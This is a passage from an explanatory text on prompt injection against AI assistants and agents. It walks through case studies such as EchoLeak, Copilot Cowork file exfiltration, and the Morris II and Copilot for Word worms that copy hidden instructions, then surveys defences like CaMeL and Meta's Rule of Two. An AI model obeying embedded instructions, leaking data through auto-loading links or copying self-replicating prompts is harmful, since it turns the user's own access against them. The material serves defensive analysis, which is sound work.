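A summariser works only with the files the buyer uploads. The supplier can influence one comparison, which might leave out his weak warranty or exaggerate a rival's delivery time. The rival bids are in the same context window as his text and would be worth stealing, but the summariser can show them only to the buyer, who already has them. If she checks the comparison against the proposals and notices the slant, she has lost only a few minutes.

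A search assistant can also look through the company's files. An instruction in the supplier's text can make it retrieve documents that the buyer never uploaded, such as the budget for the contract or the price the company paid last year. These secrets then enter the context window, though they appear only on the buyer's screen. The assistant could use them to make the supplier's bid more persuasive, for example by pointing out that it falls just within the budget. The supplier could also learn the budget if the buyer asks for a draft reply to him and sends it without noticing that it mentions the figure.

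An office agent can send email and edit the payment details in the company's supplier records. The supplier can get the agent to email the data out, so he no longer has to hope that the buyer will pass it on. The message also comes from the buyer's account, which makes it look legitimate to colleagues and to any software that checks who sent it.

If the agent can edit payment details, the supplier could have it replace another firm's bank account number with his own. When that firm sends a genuine invoice the next month, someone approves it as usual and the company pays the supplier instead. He doesn't need to win the contract for this to work, and deleting his proposal wouldn't restore the old number.

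### The confused deputy

In each of these cases, the supplier gets the assistant to use the buyer's access for his own purposes, without breaking through any access control. This makes the assistant a confused deputy.

Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the original example in 1988. A company's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Customers could choose the file where the compiler saved its debugging output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. He had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

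Every permission check in that story worked as designed. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the file, and it was. When the office agent edits a bank account number, the payment software likewise checks whether the buyer's account has permission to edit supplier records, and it does.

Attaching the customer's own permission to write to the file to each request fixes the problem for the compiler, which then never uses its wider rights for that job. This is harder to do for an agent. The customer's file name reached the compiler through a separate field, and the programmer knew who had filled it in. An agent's tool call has no label showing who prompted it, so software would have to find out that the supplier was behind the call before it could apply his lower authority.

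### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks the biggest challenge in designing agents is preventing attackers from using them to steal data. He had earlier described a "lethal trifecta" of conditions that together make such theft possible: the system has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world.

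| Assistant | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Only the uploaded files | Supplier's proposal | None intended |
| Search assistant | Company files | Supplier's proposal | None intended |
| Office agent | Company files and mail | Supplier's proposal and incoming mail | Email |

Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft. An agent without access to private data has nothing to leak. If it reads only text that the company trusts, the supplier can't give it instructions. If it can't send data outside the company, the data stays inside. Even when all three conditions hold, the theft succeeds only if the model follows the supplier's instruction.

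The test is useful because a company can apply it without knowing how well its model resists attacks. It depends on what each assistant can reach, which changes less often than the model does. But a company that applies it to one connector at a time would miss the danger. A file connector may provide the private data while a mail connector provides both the untrusted content and a way to send the data out, and each seems reasonable by itself.

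The test has two gaps. First, it covers only theft, and the change to the bank account doesn't require any data to leave the company. An agent that reads a supplier's text and can edit payment records is dangerous even if it can't send anything, so Meta's Rule of Two puts the power to change things alongside outward communication. Second, it is hard to know when an agent really has no way to communicate outward. The table lists none for the summariser because nobody gave it a tool for sending, but EchoLeak showed that the lack of such a tool isn't enough to rule out outward communication.

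### EchoLeak and links that load by themselves

When an app displays a picture from the internet, it sends a request to the server named in the picture's address. The server receives the whole address, including anything added to the end. Marketing companies have long used this to find out who has opened an email. An attacker can use it to collect private information if he can get an assistant to write that information into an address that the app then loads.

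EchoLeak, which the vulnerability register lists as CVE-2025-32711, applied this idea to Microsoft 365 Copilot. In outline, the path from email to leak looks like this:

1. Delivery. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains an embedded instruction.
2. Retrieval. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and brings the email into the context window along with internal documents.
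3. Answer. If the model follows the instruction, its answer includes a link whose address contains private information from those documents.
4. Loading. The app loads the link while displaying the answer, and the request takes the information to a server from which the attacker can collect it.

The model only writes text, and the software that displays the text sends the data. The employee doesn't have to click on anything, and the model doesn't have to call a tool that sends data. Copilot met all three of Willison's conditions because the display software could contact the outside world, but anyone who judged it by its list of tools would have counted only two.

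Fortune (2025) reports that the attack bypassed protections meant to limit users to their own files. In the sequence above, Copilot reads only what the employee has permission to read, so those protections detect no violation. The data is exposed afterwards, when it leaves with the link.

Microsoft told Fortune that it had fixed EchoLeak before it affected any customers. The flaw is therefore evidence that such a leak was possible, not that anyone used it to steal data. The fix didn't eliminate similar flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a later one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak, which Microsoft rated critical and has also fixed. That attack started with a crafted link instead of a planted email, but the data again leaked through content that loaded automatically with the answer.

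So even the buyer's summariser can leak. The rival bids are in its context window, and if the app loads outside pictures, the supplier could use his instruction to have them sent to him. He can still steal only what the assistant can read, which is three proposals if it is a summariser, but anything it can find in the company's files if it is a search assistant.

### Copilot Cowork

*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes the same weakness in an agent. The company is not the filter of the same name that did badly on résumés. Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft 365 agent that works with the user's own permissions across her mail, files and Teams, Microsoft's chat application.

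According to Microsoft's documentation, Cowork asks for permission before sensitive actions such as sending an email or posting in Teams. PromptArmor found that Cowork sent messages without asking when the recipient was the user herself, and she had no setting to change this. Such a message could still leak information, because it could contain a picture from an outside website, and opening the message would trigger the same kind of request as in EchoLeak.

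Cowork could also create download links that work without a password for anyone who has them. In the demonstration, the user asked for a review of her week. The embedded instruction led the agent to find her recent files, create a download link for each and put the links in a Teams message to her. The agent did not need her approval for any of these steps. When she opened the message, the links went to the attacker, who could then download the files.

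This is an almost exact example of the confused deputy problem. The attacker had no permission to access the files, but the agent used the user's permissions to create links that required none to open. Each feature had a legitimate use, and PromptArmor presents the result as a risk in the system's design rather than a specific bug.

The attack worked in all five trials, but a method that works only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding five times in a row. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results, but the steps are specific enough for others to check.

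It is less certain how well the result applies to the supplier's proposal. The instruction was in a skill file that the user had found online and uploaded. An agent is supposed to follow the instructions in a skill file, and only five of this file's 81 lines were harmful. PromptArmor argues that the attack doesn't depend on where the instruction comes from and names web pages and connectors as other possible sources. The steps after the agent accepts the instruction would be the same, but the agent could be much less likely to accept an instruction from a sentence in a proposal.

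Cowork's automatic setting switched between Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6. When PromptArmor selected Opus 4.7 for the whole job instead, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. A more capable model may be harder to mislead, but once misled, it also carries out the attacker's instructions more effectively.

PromptArmor's report includes no response from Microsoft. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, also by PromptArmor, describes Microsoft's response to a different flaw, which let an attacker's code get past the restrictions on Cowork's network access. PromptArmor reported that flaw on 24 June 2026. Microsoft asked for more information a month later and confirmed on 19 August that it had dealt with the problem. A specific bug like this can be fixed, but the risk from messages to oneself comes from several features working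 as designed, and changing any of them would affect legitimate users.

PromptArmor writes in its guide for administrators that the risk from Cowork depends mainly on what data it can reach and what actions it can take. The model's resistance to attack still matters, but customers have more control over the agent's permissions.

### What happens between reading and acting

The buyer who receives a slanted summary has a chance to catch the model's mistake before she makes her decision. An agent often makes the tool call first, and she reads about it later, if at all. Cowork can also run scheduled tasks, which repeat without anyone watching. A weekly review is a natural task to schedule, and one poisoned by a manipulated document could leak new files every week.

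Even a user who notices something odd may be too late to stop an attack. With the network flaw that Microsoft fixed in August, pressing the stop button ended the agent's turn, but the attacker's code kept running in the background.

Mistakes also add up over a long task. If each step carries a 1% chance of an error that nobody corrects, a 50-step task goes wrong 39% of the time. More steps don't always favour the attacker. If his plan needs four independent steps and each works 80% of the time, the whole plan works only 41% of the time. But the steps usually aren't independent, because once a model has accepted a false reason for the first step, the same reason supports the next ones. Cowork completed every step in all five trials.

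An agent's output can also become input for itself or another agent. When the office agent copies a new bank account number from the proposal into the supplier records, a second agent that prepares payments will find the number in the company's own database, where nothing marks it as an outsider's claim. If the office agent copies the embedded instruction into a new file, the attack can spread to any agent that reads that file.

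Some actions are easy to reverse. The company can restore an edited file from an earlier version and put a deleted appointment back in the calendar, as long as someone notices. It can correct the bank account number too, but it may not recover the payments already made. It can't take back a leaked document, and although it can change a leaked password, the supplier will still know what his rivals bid.

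The user may see nothing unusual, which can delay discovery of the attack. Agents in the Gray Swan competition often gave replies that showed no sign of it. In Cowork, the user could expand a list of the agent's actions and see that it had used Teams, but the list never showed the content of the message. A buyer given a slanted comparison can at least read it and check it against the bids.

### What a successful attack costs

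Multiplying the five factors from the beginning shows how the two trends combine. The numbers here are invented. A company's assistants read 10,000 outside documents a year, and 1 in 1,000 of these is hostile. The assistants read the embedded instruction in 90% of the hostile documents and carry it out in 2% of those cases.

successful attacks per year = 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.18

Suppose the assistant only writes, and a successful attack costs €500, perhaps because the buyer picks a slightly worse bid. The expected loss is 0.18 × €500, or €90 a year. If the assistant can change payment details and a successful attack costs €50,000, the expected loss is €9,000 a year. The documents and the model are the same in both cases, so the hundredfold difference comes entirely from what the assistant can do.

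| Assistant | Documents | Compliance rate | Successes a year | Loss per success | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only writes | 10,000 | 2% | 0.18 | €500 | €90 |
| Can change payments | 10,000 | 2% | 0.18 | €50,000 | €9,000 |
| Can change payments, better model | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.018 | €50,000 | €900 |
| Can change payments, better model, more documents | 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.18 | €50,000 | €9,000 |

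A better model with a tenth of the compliance rate reduces the expected loss to €900. If the company then lets its agents read ten times as many documents, the expected loss returns to €9,000. This could easily happen, because people are more willing to connect a model to their mailboxes and drives when it resists attacks better. Real improvements between models can be much smaller than tenfold. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of a single attack attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark fell by a factor of 2.5. If a company let its agents read 2.5 times as many documents after upgrading and the other factors stayed the same, its expected loss would be the same as before the upgrade.

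The table uses the same success rate for redirecting a payment as for slanting a summary. This is probably wrong, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, resisted external leaks far better than internal ones. Suppose the assistant follows 20% of the instructions to slant a comparison but only 2% of the instructions to change an account number. The text-only assistant then causes a loss of €900 a year, from 1.8 successful attacks at €500 each. The expected loss from the payments agent is still larger, but by a factor of ten instead of a hundred. A company with many text-only assistants and few agents could lose more to bad advice than to redirected payments.

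The expected loss of €9,000 a year is also an average of mostly loss-free years and occasional years with losses of €50,000 or more. If exactly ten hostile documents arrive each year and each has a 1.8% chance of success, the company has a 17% chance of at least one successful attack in a given year and about a 40% chance of getting through five years without one. A clean five-year record would therefore be weak evidence that its agents are safe.

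## How instructions copy themselves from one document to the next

A leaked price list or a changed account number does damage in one place, but an embedded instruction can spread if the assistant copies it into something it writes. Suppose the buyer has her assistant draft an evaluation report from the three proposals, and the supplier's proposal contains an instruction to favour his bid and to copy the instruction itself into the report. If the assistant complies, and a colleague gives the report to his own assistant next year as source material for another tender, the instruction enters that assistant's context window, although the colleague has never seen the proposal.

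An instruction can copy itself from one document to the next only when the agent that reads it also writes documents that other people's agents will read. Assistants built into email and word processors can spread it because people use them to write for others, but a summariser whose answers stay on the user's screen can't. Security researchers call a self-copying instruction a worm, their usual name for malware that copies itself from one machine to another, and a document that contains one is a carrier.

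### Morris II

The first demonstration came from Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. Their target was an email assistant that stores every message and searches the store when it drafts a reply. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction, p, that tells the model to copy p into whatever it writes and to add private details from the user's other emails:

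model(other emails + p) → reply + private details + p

The assistant copies the instructions, p, from its input into its reply, so the reply can infect the next assistant. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and a later search may bring it into that assistant's context window.

The worm spreads only if the search finds the infected email and the model then copies the instruction and leaks data. In the first version of the study, Cohen and colleagues multiplied the two rates, using 50 stored emails. These are their results for Gemini Pro:

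| Emails in the context window | Search finds the infected email | Model copies and leaks | Emails received per new infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 5–10% | 100% | 10–20 |
| 20–30 | 20–60% | 40–80% | 2–5 |
| 35–50 | 65–100% | 0–30% | about 10 |

Fetching more emails made the search more likely to include the infected one, but the model copied the instruction less reliably when it had more text to handle. The worm therefore spread fastest when the search returned a moderate number of emails.

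Cohen and colleagues later repeated the work with 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees and the model Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 20 emails in the context window, about one in five replies or expanded drafts both leaked private data and copied the instruction.

That rate depends heavily on the mailboxes being small. Each held about 100 emails, so a search that returned 20 would include any given email a fifth of the time by chance. When the search returned 70% of a mailbox, it included the infected email 77.1% of the time if that email opened with a description of Enron, only slightly above the 70% expected by chance, and 19.5% of the time if it opened with general thanks. In a mailbox of many thousands of emails, a worm would rarely reach the model unless the attacker tailored it to likely requests, as Chang and colleagues did with their emails.

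The model reliably copied the instruction once it had read it. The researchers simulated chains of 20 employees in which each generated email went to the next person and always entered the context window. Up to the eleventh hop, more than 90% of the emails contained an exact copy of the instruction and leaked data. By the twentieth, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on how many other emails the model read. Nobody edited the drafts along the way, though a real user might.

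*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Morris II, usually called a zero-click attack, still depends on the application storing, retrieving and processing the email automatically. Cohen and colleagues tested only assistants they had built themselves, to avoid releasing a worm.

### The Copilot for Word disclosure

*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, July 2026) shows similar copying in a commercial product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. The attack starts with a single manipulated document. In Måløy's example, an employee downloads a market analysis from a trusted website that an attacker has compromised, then uses it as a source for a financial report.

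1. Reading. Copilot reads the analysis while drafting the report and treats the embedded instruction as part of the employee's request.
2. Altering. It changes the company's own figures in the draft.
3. Copying. It adds the instruction to the report, where a person won't see it.
4. Reuse. The employee shares the report. When a colleague uses it as a source for another report, Copilot alters that one too and copies the instruction again.

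The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes the test. Copilot halved every financial figure in a first-quarter report and added the instruction in white, eight-point text, without telling the user about either change. Måløy then removed the original document and used only the infected report as a source for a second-quarter draft. Copilot again halved the figures and copied the instruction. The model could read the text because Word removes colour and font size before passing a document to it.

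Copilot can pick up the manipulated document without the user attaching it. In one test, it searched OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for a quarterly report and also picked up the malicious analysis, which was outside the folder with the other sources. But someone still has to start a drafting or editing task at every hop, so the attack isn't zero-click, and the carrier has to be among the documents that Copilot reads for that task.

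Microsoft tried to stop the attack twice before Måløy published:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behaviour |
| 3 April | First mitigation goes live with a new editing feature |
| 9 April | Måløy confirms that his original wording no longer works, but succeeds with a different instruction |
| 14 July | Second mitigation: Microsoft upgrades the underlying model to GPT-5.5 |
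| 15 July | Måløy reproduces the whole chain on the newer GPT-5.6, using modified instructions |
| 28 July | Måløy publishes; the attack still works |

The April mitigation blocked one wording, and the July one relied on a more resistant model. Måløy got past both by changing his text, as adaptive attackers have done with other defences. His success on GPT-5.6 shows that the newer model could still be misled, but it doesn't show how often.

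Måløy withheld the full wording and described only the class of attack. He argued that organisations couldn't reduce a risk they didn't know about, and that this class had no robust mitigation. According to Telepolis' *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie*, he had offered Microsoft two more weeks after the July test, and another fix was being prepared. When The Hacker News published its article, it found no separate Microsoft advisory on the flaw and no entry in the public vulnerability registers. Microsoft said its injection filters help block such attacks but may not be available everywhere in Copilot. This was the position in late July, and Microsoft may have changed the product since.

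### Why a colleague's file gets past the usual advice

Måløy advises customers to treat outside documents as untrusted, review attachments before using them with Copilot, and check what Copilot has written before sharing it. Distrusting outside documents works only until the instruction enters a company document. After that, the document containing it has a colleague's name on it, is stored on the company's drive and is mostly genuine work. The second buyer has no reason to distrust last year's evaluation report, and the file's history may not show that any of its text came from a supplier.

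Technical controls based on authorship have the same weakness. The author filter that Nakibly and Babo recommended for GitHub would remove a stranger's hidden comment, but it would keep an instruction that a member's agent had copied into a comment under the member's name. Checks on incoming email also miss a document that an employee's AI assistant produced inside the company.

Reviewing the finished report is a better safeguard in principle, because a reviewer can catch the instruction before the file goes any further. But a reviewer who sees only the visible page may correct the halved figures and leave the hidden text in place. The report then looks right, yet it still contains the instruction and can pass it on. Removing hidden text from files before an assistant reads them would help at every step, whoever wrote the file, but it would not remove an instruction written as an ordinary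 visible paragraph.

Måløy also proposes that generated documents record their sources and the changes the model made. Telepolis notes that this wouldn't prevent an infection but would help people trace it afterwards. Without such a record, a company that found one infected document would have to work out which files people had drafted from it, and which they had drafted from those.

### When a chain grows and when it dies out

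Whether a worm spreads or fades depends on how many new carriers each carrier produces. A simple model, similar to those used for infectious diseases, is:

new carriers per carrier = times reused with an AI assistant × compliance rate × chance that the instruction survives copying and editing

The compliance rate here is the share of those uses in which the assistant obeys the instruction to copy. If the result is below one, each generation is smaller than the last on average and the chain dies out. Above one, it can keep growing until people stop using the files, clean them or run out of uninfected documents to write. All the numbers in this table are invented:

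| Carrier | Times reused | Compliance rate | Survival | New carriers per carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary report | 4 | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Popular report | 10 | 30% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Popular report, better model | 10 | 5% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Template, better model | 60 | 5% | 50% | 1.5 |

If each carrier produces an average of 0.4 new carriers, one carrier leads to an average of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, carriers in total, including the original. If the average is 1.5, the tenth generation alone contains an average of 1.5^10, or about 58. The worm can still die out early by chance. If each carrier is used ten times and each use has an independent 15% chance of producing a new carrier, about 37% of chains die out.

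The popular report and the template both produce 1.5 carriers, but the popular report leads to a growing chain only if the documents drafted from it are equally popular. A template mostly produces ordinary reports, and with the better model each of those produces only 4 × 5% × 50%, or 0.1, carriers. An infected template would therefore produce fewer than two new carriers in total, unless people kept using it. Similarly, a single series of quarterly reports, each drafted from the one before, can pass an instruction on for a long time but can't multiply it.

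The model doesn't account for how long a document takes to produce its next carrier, which may be three months for a quarterly report but only minutes for an email. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the conference version of the Morris II study, comes closest to measuring a spread rate. In its test network of email assistants, each infected client compromised 20 new ones within the first one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection in five emails, 20 infections would take about 100 emails, all to people whose assistants weren't yet infected. Employees who mostly write to the same few colleagues would spread the worm more slowly.

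None of these studies measured how often employees reuse a document with an AI assistant, or how often a hidden instruction survives their editing. Survival could depend heavily on how employees reuse documents, since saving a whole report under a new name keeps the hidden text but copying two paragraphs into a new file leaves it behind. More is known about how often assistants follow hidden instructions, but the workspace tests measured this for instructions other than ones to copy themselves. An assistant may be more likely to copy text into a report than to email a stranger, just as DeepSeek V4 Flash treated creating an internal file as harmless.

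A filter can also reduce survival by looking for copied text. Cohen and colleagues built one, the Virtual Donkey, that compares what the model read with what it wrote. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless outputs. False alarms would probably be more common in Word, because reports often repeat passages from their sources. An attacker could also try to evade the filter by having the model reword the instruction each time it copies it.

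### Instructions kept in an assistant's memory

An instruction can also persist in one user's account. Many assistants save facts and preferences, such as a preference for short answers, and use them in later conversations. If an attacker gets a false entry into this memory, the assistant treats it as the user's own preference. The entry remains even after the document is deleted or the conversation is closed.

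Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were trying to do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Such a button opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in, both for a summary and for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this type from 31 companies in links that passed through email. All were real businesses, including one that sells security products. Free tools make the buttons easy to add to a website.

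The text from these buttons reaches the assistant as the user's own message, so it doesn't fit the definition of indirect prompt injection. This makes it harder to resist in one respect, because an assistant that ignored instructions in documents would still accept one that seems to come from the user, who is entitled to give it. Instructions embedded in documents can target the same memory. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, Måløy had earlier found that a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when the user asked for a summary. The memory persisted across web and work sessions until she deleted it. Microsoft has since fixed that flaw for all customers.

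Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and it could no longer reproduce some reported behaviours. Microsoft still calls the practice widespread, while a security specialist quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* says attackers aren't yet using memory poisoning broadly. Both can be true, because the companies Microsoft found were promoting themselves, not stealing data.

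A poisoned memory persists but doesn't spread in the way a carrier does:

| Where the instruction is | Whose assistant it can affect | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory | One user's | Delete the entry |
| Message in an email store | The user's, then those of people who receive infected replies | Remove it from every mailbox it has reached |
| Generated document | Anyone's who uses the file as a source | Find and clean every carrier |

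If a supplier gets an instruction to favour him into the buyer's saved memories, her assistant may follow it in every comparison she asks for over the next year. Her colleagues' assistants may read her slanted reports and repeat the recommendation, but this spreads only a false claim, which the colleagues can check. Their assistants don't receive an instruction to favour the supplier or to copy anything. A saved memory adds to expected harm mainly by raising the loss per success, because one success affects many later answers, while a worm adds new manipulated documents for other agents to read.

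### Demonstrations, not outbreaks

All the self-copying attacks described here are demonstrations by researchers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that Morris II showed such a worm was feasible but did not spread on public email systems. The Hacker News points out that Måløy's disclosure reports no use of the Word attack by criminals.

The demonstrations have moved closer to real products. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) counts three AI worms, including AgentHopper, which spreads between coding assistants through the code repositories they work on. *AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II for its simplified test applications and describes an attack that spreads among agents running on OpenClaw, an existing agent platform. The attack is also designed to persist, whereas an infected email has no effect once searches stop returning it. *Autonomous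 LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes worms that spread across several platforms, again in controlled research environments.

A slow worm in documents might go unnoticed for some time, since it runs no malicious program and each infected file comes from a normal drafting task. The lack of a known outbreak in these accounts is therefore weaker evidence that none has occurred than it would be for a worm that crashes computers. But an attack as destructive as halving every figure would probably attract attention before it spread far, so an attacker who wanted it to spread would do better with smaller changes.

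Self-copying also isn't useful for every purpose. Morris II sends the stolen data to whoever the user was writing to, not to the attacker, because the instruction affects an email's contents but not its recipient. The leak may embarrass the user, but it doesn't benefit the attacker. A supplier who wants recommendations has a stronger motive to use self-copying, because each report that repeats his instruction could win him business even if no data reaches him.

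## Limiting what an agent can do after it has read a document

Training a model to resist embedded instructions, filtering what it reads and removing hidden text all make an agent less likely to obey the supplier, but none rules it out. A company therefore also has to limit the harm its agent can do if it does obey.

### Why the model can't be the last safeguard

David C's reason for this change of aim is that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, which fixes the root cause of SQL injection. Detecting injections, training models to rank instructions and marking outside text as data are all attempts to add a separation between instructions and data that the models lack.

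He therefore recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary software that limits the system's actions regardless of what the model writes. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests the task may not be a good use of a language model. He also warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

His argument is about guarantees, so it holds even though attacks on the newest models rarely succeed. An attack success rate of 0.2% per attempt may be acceptable for an assistant that summarises proposals, but not for one that can change payment details. He considers the problem urgent because of the history of SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when much of the web already ran on databases but few sites were protected, and it took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. He fears that companies will repeat this by building language models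 into most of their applications before they have protected them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that a developer can apply before building anything. An agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties in one session, meaning one context window:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
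- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or they must pass some other reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, and Meta intends it to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

The buyer's company could set up her agent in three ways that satisfy the rule:

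| Properties | What the agent does | What it can't do unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Compares the proposals with the budget and last year's contract, and shows her the result | Email a supplier or update his record |
| A and C | Researches suppliers on the web and fills in enquiry forms, without access to company files | Check a bid against the budget |
| B and C | Works on company files and sends email, but reads nothing from outsiders | Open a proposal, an invoice or a supplier's email |

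The rule forbids some of the tasks she most wants an agent to do. The agent couldn't answer suppliers' questions overnight from the tender file, or match an invoice to an order and schedule the payment. Both tasks involve reading an outsider's text, using company data and then acting. Meta concedes that the rule doesn't suit some sought-after uses well, especially background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective.

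An agent may change its properties during a session as long as the path from untrusted input to harm stays blocked. For example, it could research the suppliers on the web, lose its ability to communicate for the rest of the session, and only then open the budget.

It can be hard to tell which properties an agent has. Meta suggests filtering an agent's sources by author, but the filter misses an instruction that Copilot has copied into a colleague's report. An agent that reads only internal files can therefore have all three properties without anyone realising. The table's first agent also gains an outward channel if the app loads pictures from the internet, as EchoLeak showed. The rule doesn't address misleading answers, so the supplier could still slant the comparison.

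### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which lets one agent read outside text, use private data and act, but controls how these are connected. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes CaMeL's main parts. Suppose the buyer asks the agent to compare the three proposals in the tender folder and email the comparison to her manager.

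1. Plan. A planning model receives her request but not the proposals. It writes a short program that opens the three files, gets the price, delivery time and warranty from each, builds a table and emails it to the manager.
2. Read. When the program needs a price, it calls a second model, which reads the proposal and returns the figure. This model has no tools and can't change the program.
3. Label. Software attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it. The finished table carries the labels of everything that went into it.
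4. Check. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool examines the labels. The mail policy could require that the address came from the buyer's request and that the recipient may see everything in the message.
5. Act. If the call passes, software runs it. If it fails, software blocks it.

If the supplier's proposal tells the agent to send him the rival bids, only the reading model receives that instruction, and it can't send email. The planning model has already written the program without seeing his text, so he can't add a step. As in a parameterised query, the commands are fixed before any outside text arrives. Unlike a parameterised query, this design needs the reading model to interpret his text, and that model could return a false price.

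### How many tasks the agent still completes

In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, chat, banking and travel tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 without extra defences completed 83 of the 96 tasks (86.5%) when nobody attacked it. With CaMeL in its strict setting, it completed 35 (36.5%).

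These figures come from an independent test of one configuration. Choi and colleagues had extended CaMeL's policies to cover the agent's final answer as well as its tool calls. The strict setting also tracks indirect influence. If a program sends an acceptance when a supplier's price is below €10,000 and a rejection otherwise, the price determines which message is sent, even though neither message contains it. Tracking this influence closes a gap in the protection, but it also adds conditions under which the software blocks a call.

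In AgentDojo, only 0.2% of 935 attempts to attack the agent with embedded instructions succeeded when it had no extra defences. That result alone would not justify this drawback. But AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and people competing to break newer models have succeeded much more often. CaMeL's advantage is that its limits don't depend on the model recognising an attack, and attacks that the model already resists can't measure how useful that is.

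Girrens and Wang found a similar loss of usefulness in their own system, SPA, which also fixes the plan first. When they switched on label checks, the share of tasks it completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks stopped about 53% of runs, typically because the plan used outside data in a sensitive action. The number of successful attacks, out of 949, fell from four to zero. All four were in a single banking task. Both completion rates are low partly because Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, but the drop has a more general cause. To pay an invoice, an agent needs an account number that usually comes from the invoice, so a policy that rejects account numbers from outside documents blocks payment of genuine invoices as well as forged ones.

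### Simpler designs

CaMeL is the most elaborate of several designs that restrict an agent after it has read untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) compare six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

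| Pattern | How it works | What a manipulated document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing, because the model doesn't read it |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading any outside text | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without powers reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about itself |
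| Dual model | A planner with tools handles outside text only through placeholders | Falsify the value behind a placeholder |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply, since the pattern targets instructions in the request |

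Map-reduce works well for comparing bids. A separate, isolated model reads each proposal and returns three numbers for the price, delivery time and warranty, and ordinary software ranks the results. A supplier's text is never in the same context window as the rival bids, so it can't be used to steal or alter them. A supplier can still make the model report a false price for his own bid, but he could also have written a false price in the proposal.

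The buyer loses any information, such as how convincing a supplier's maintenance plan is, that doesn't fit into a number or a choice from a fixed list. If the isolated model returned a written summary instead, the summary could carry the embedded instruction to the next model.

Several designs from 2026 try to recover flexibility. In the system of Wen and colleagues, the main agent hands each tool call to a worker with its own context window. The worker returns values in a fixed format that ordinary software checks, and the main agent can use them to choose its next step. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, and the agent completed 64.36% of tasks, slightly more than the 63.54% it completed without the defence. With isolation alone, attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time. Keeping instructions away from the main agent can therefore have very little effect on how many tasks it completes.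 However, the format check can confirm only that an account number has the right number of digits, not that it belongs to the right firm.

In *ClawGuard*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reject CaMeL for open-ended agents because these agents choose their tool calls as they go. Their system derives rules from the user's request and asks the user to confirm them before the agent uses any tool. Software then checks the tool, file path and internet destination of every call. The system blocked every attack on three benchmarks, though the models already resisted at least 92.78% of attacks without it. When the attacker's instructions were in skill files, it raised the share of attacks that failed from 56.67% to 86.67%.

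*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether an action depends on a document. Before the agent acts, software reruns its decision with a cleaned copy of the text, without carrying out any actions. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the software flags the document as suspect, and the agent continues from the cleaned copy. In AgentDojo tests on three models, no attack succeeded, and agents under attack completed an average of 76.10% of tasks. The system wrongly intervened in 2.06% to 5.15% of harmless cases. The check relies on how a model behaves in the reruns, so it does not set the kind of firm limit David C recommends, and an attacker may find text that survives the cleaning.

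### False data in a correct plan

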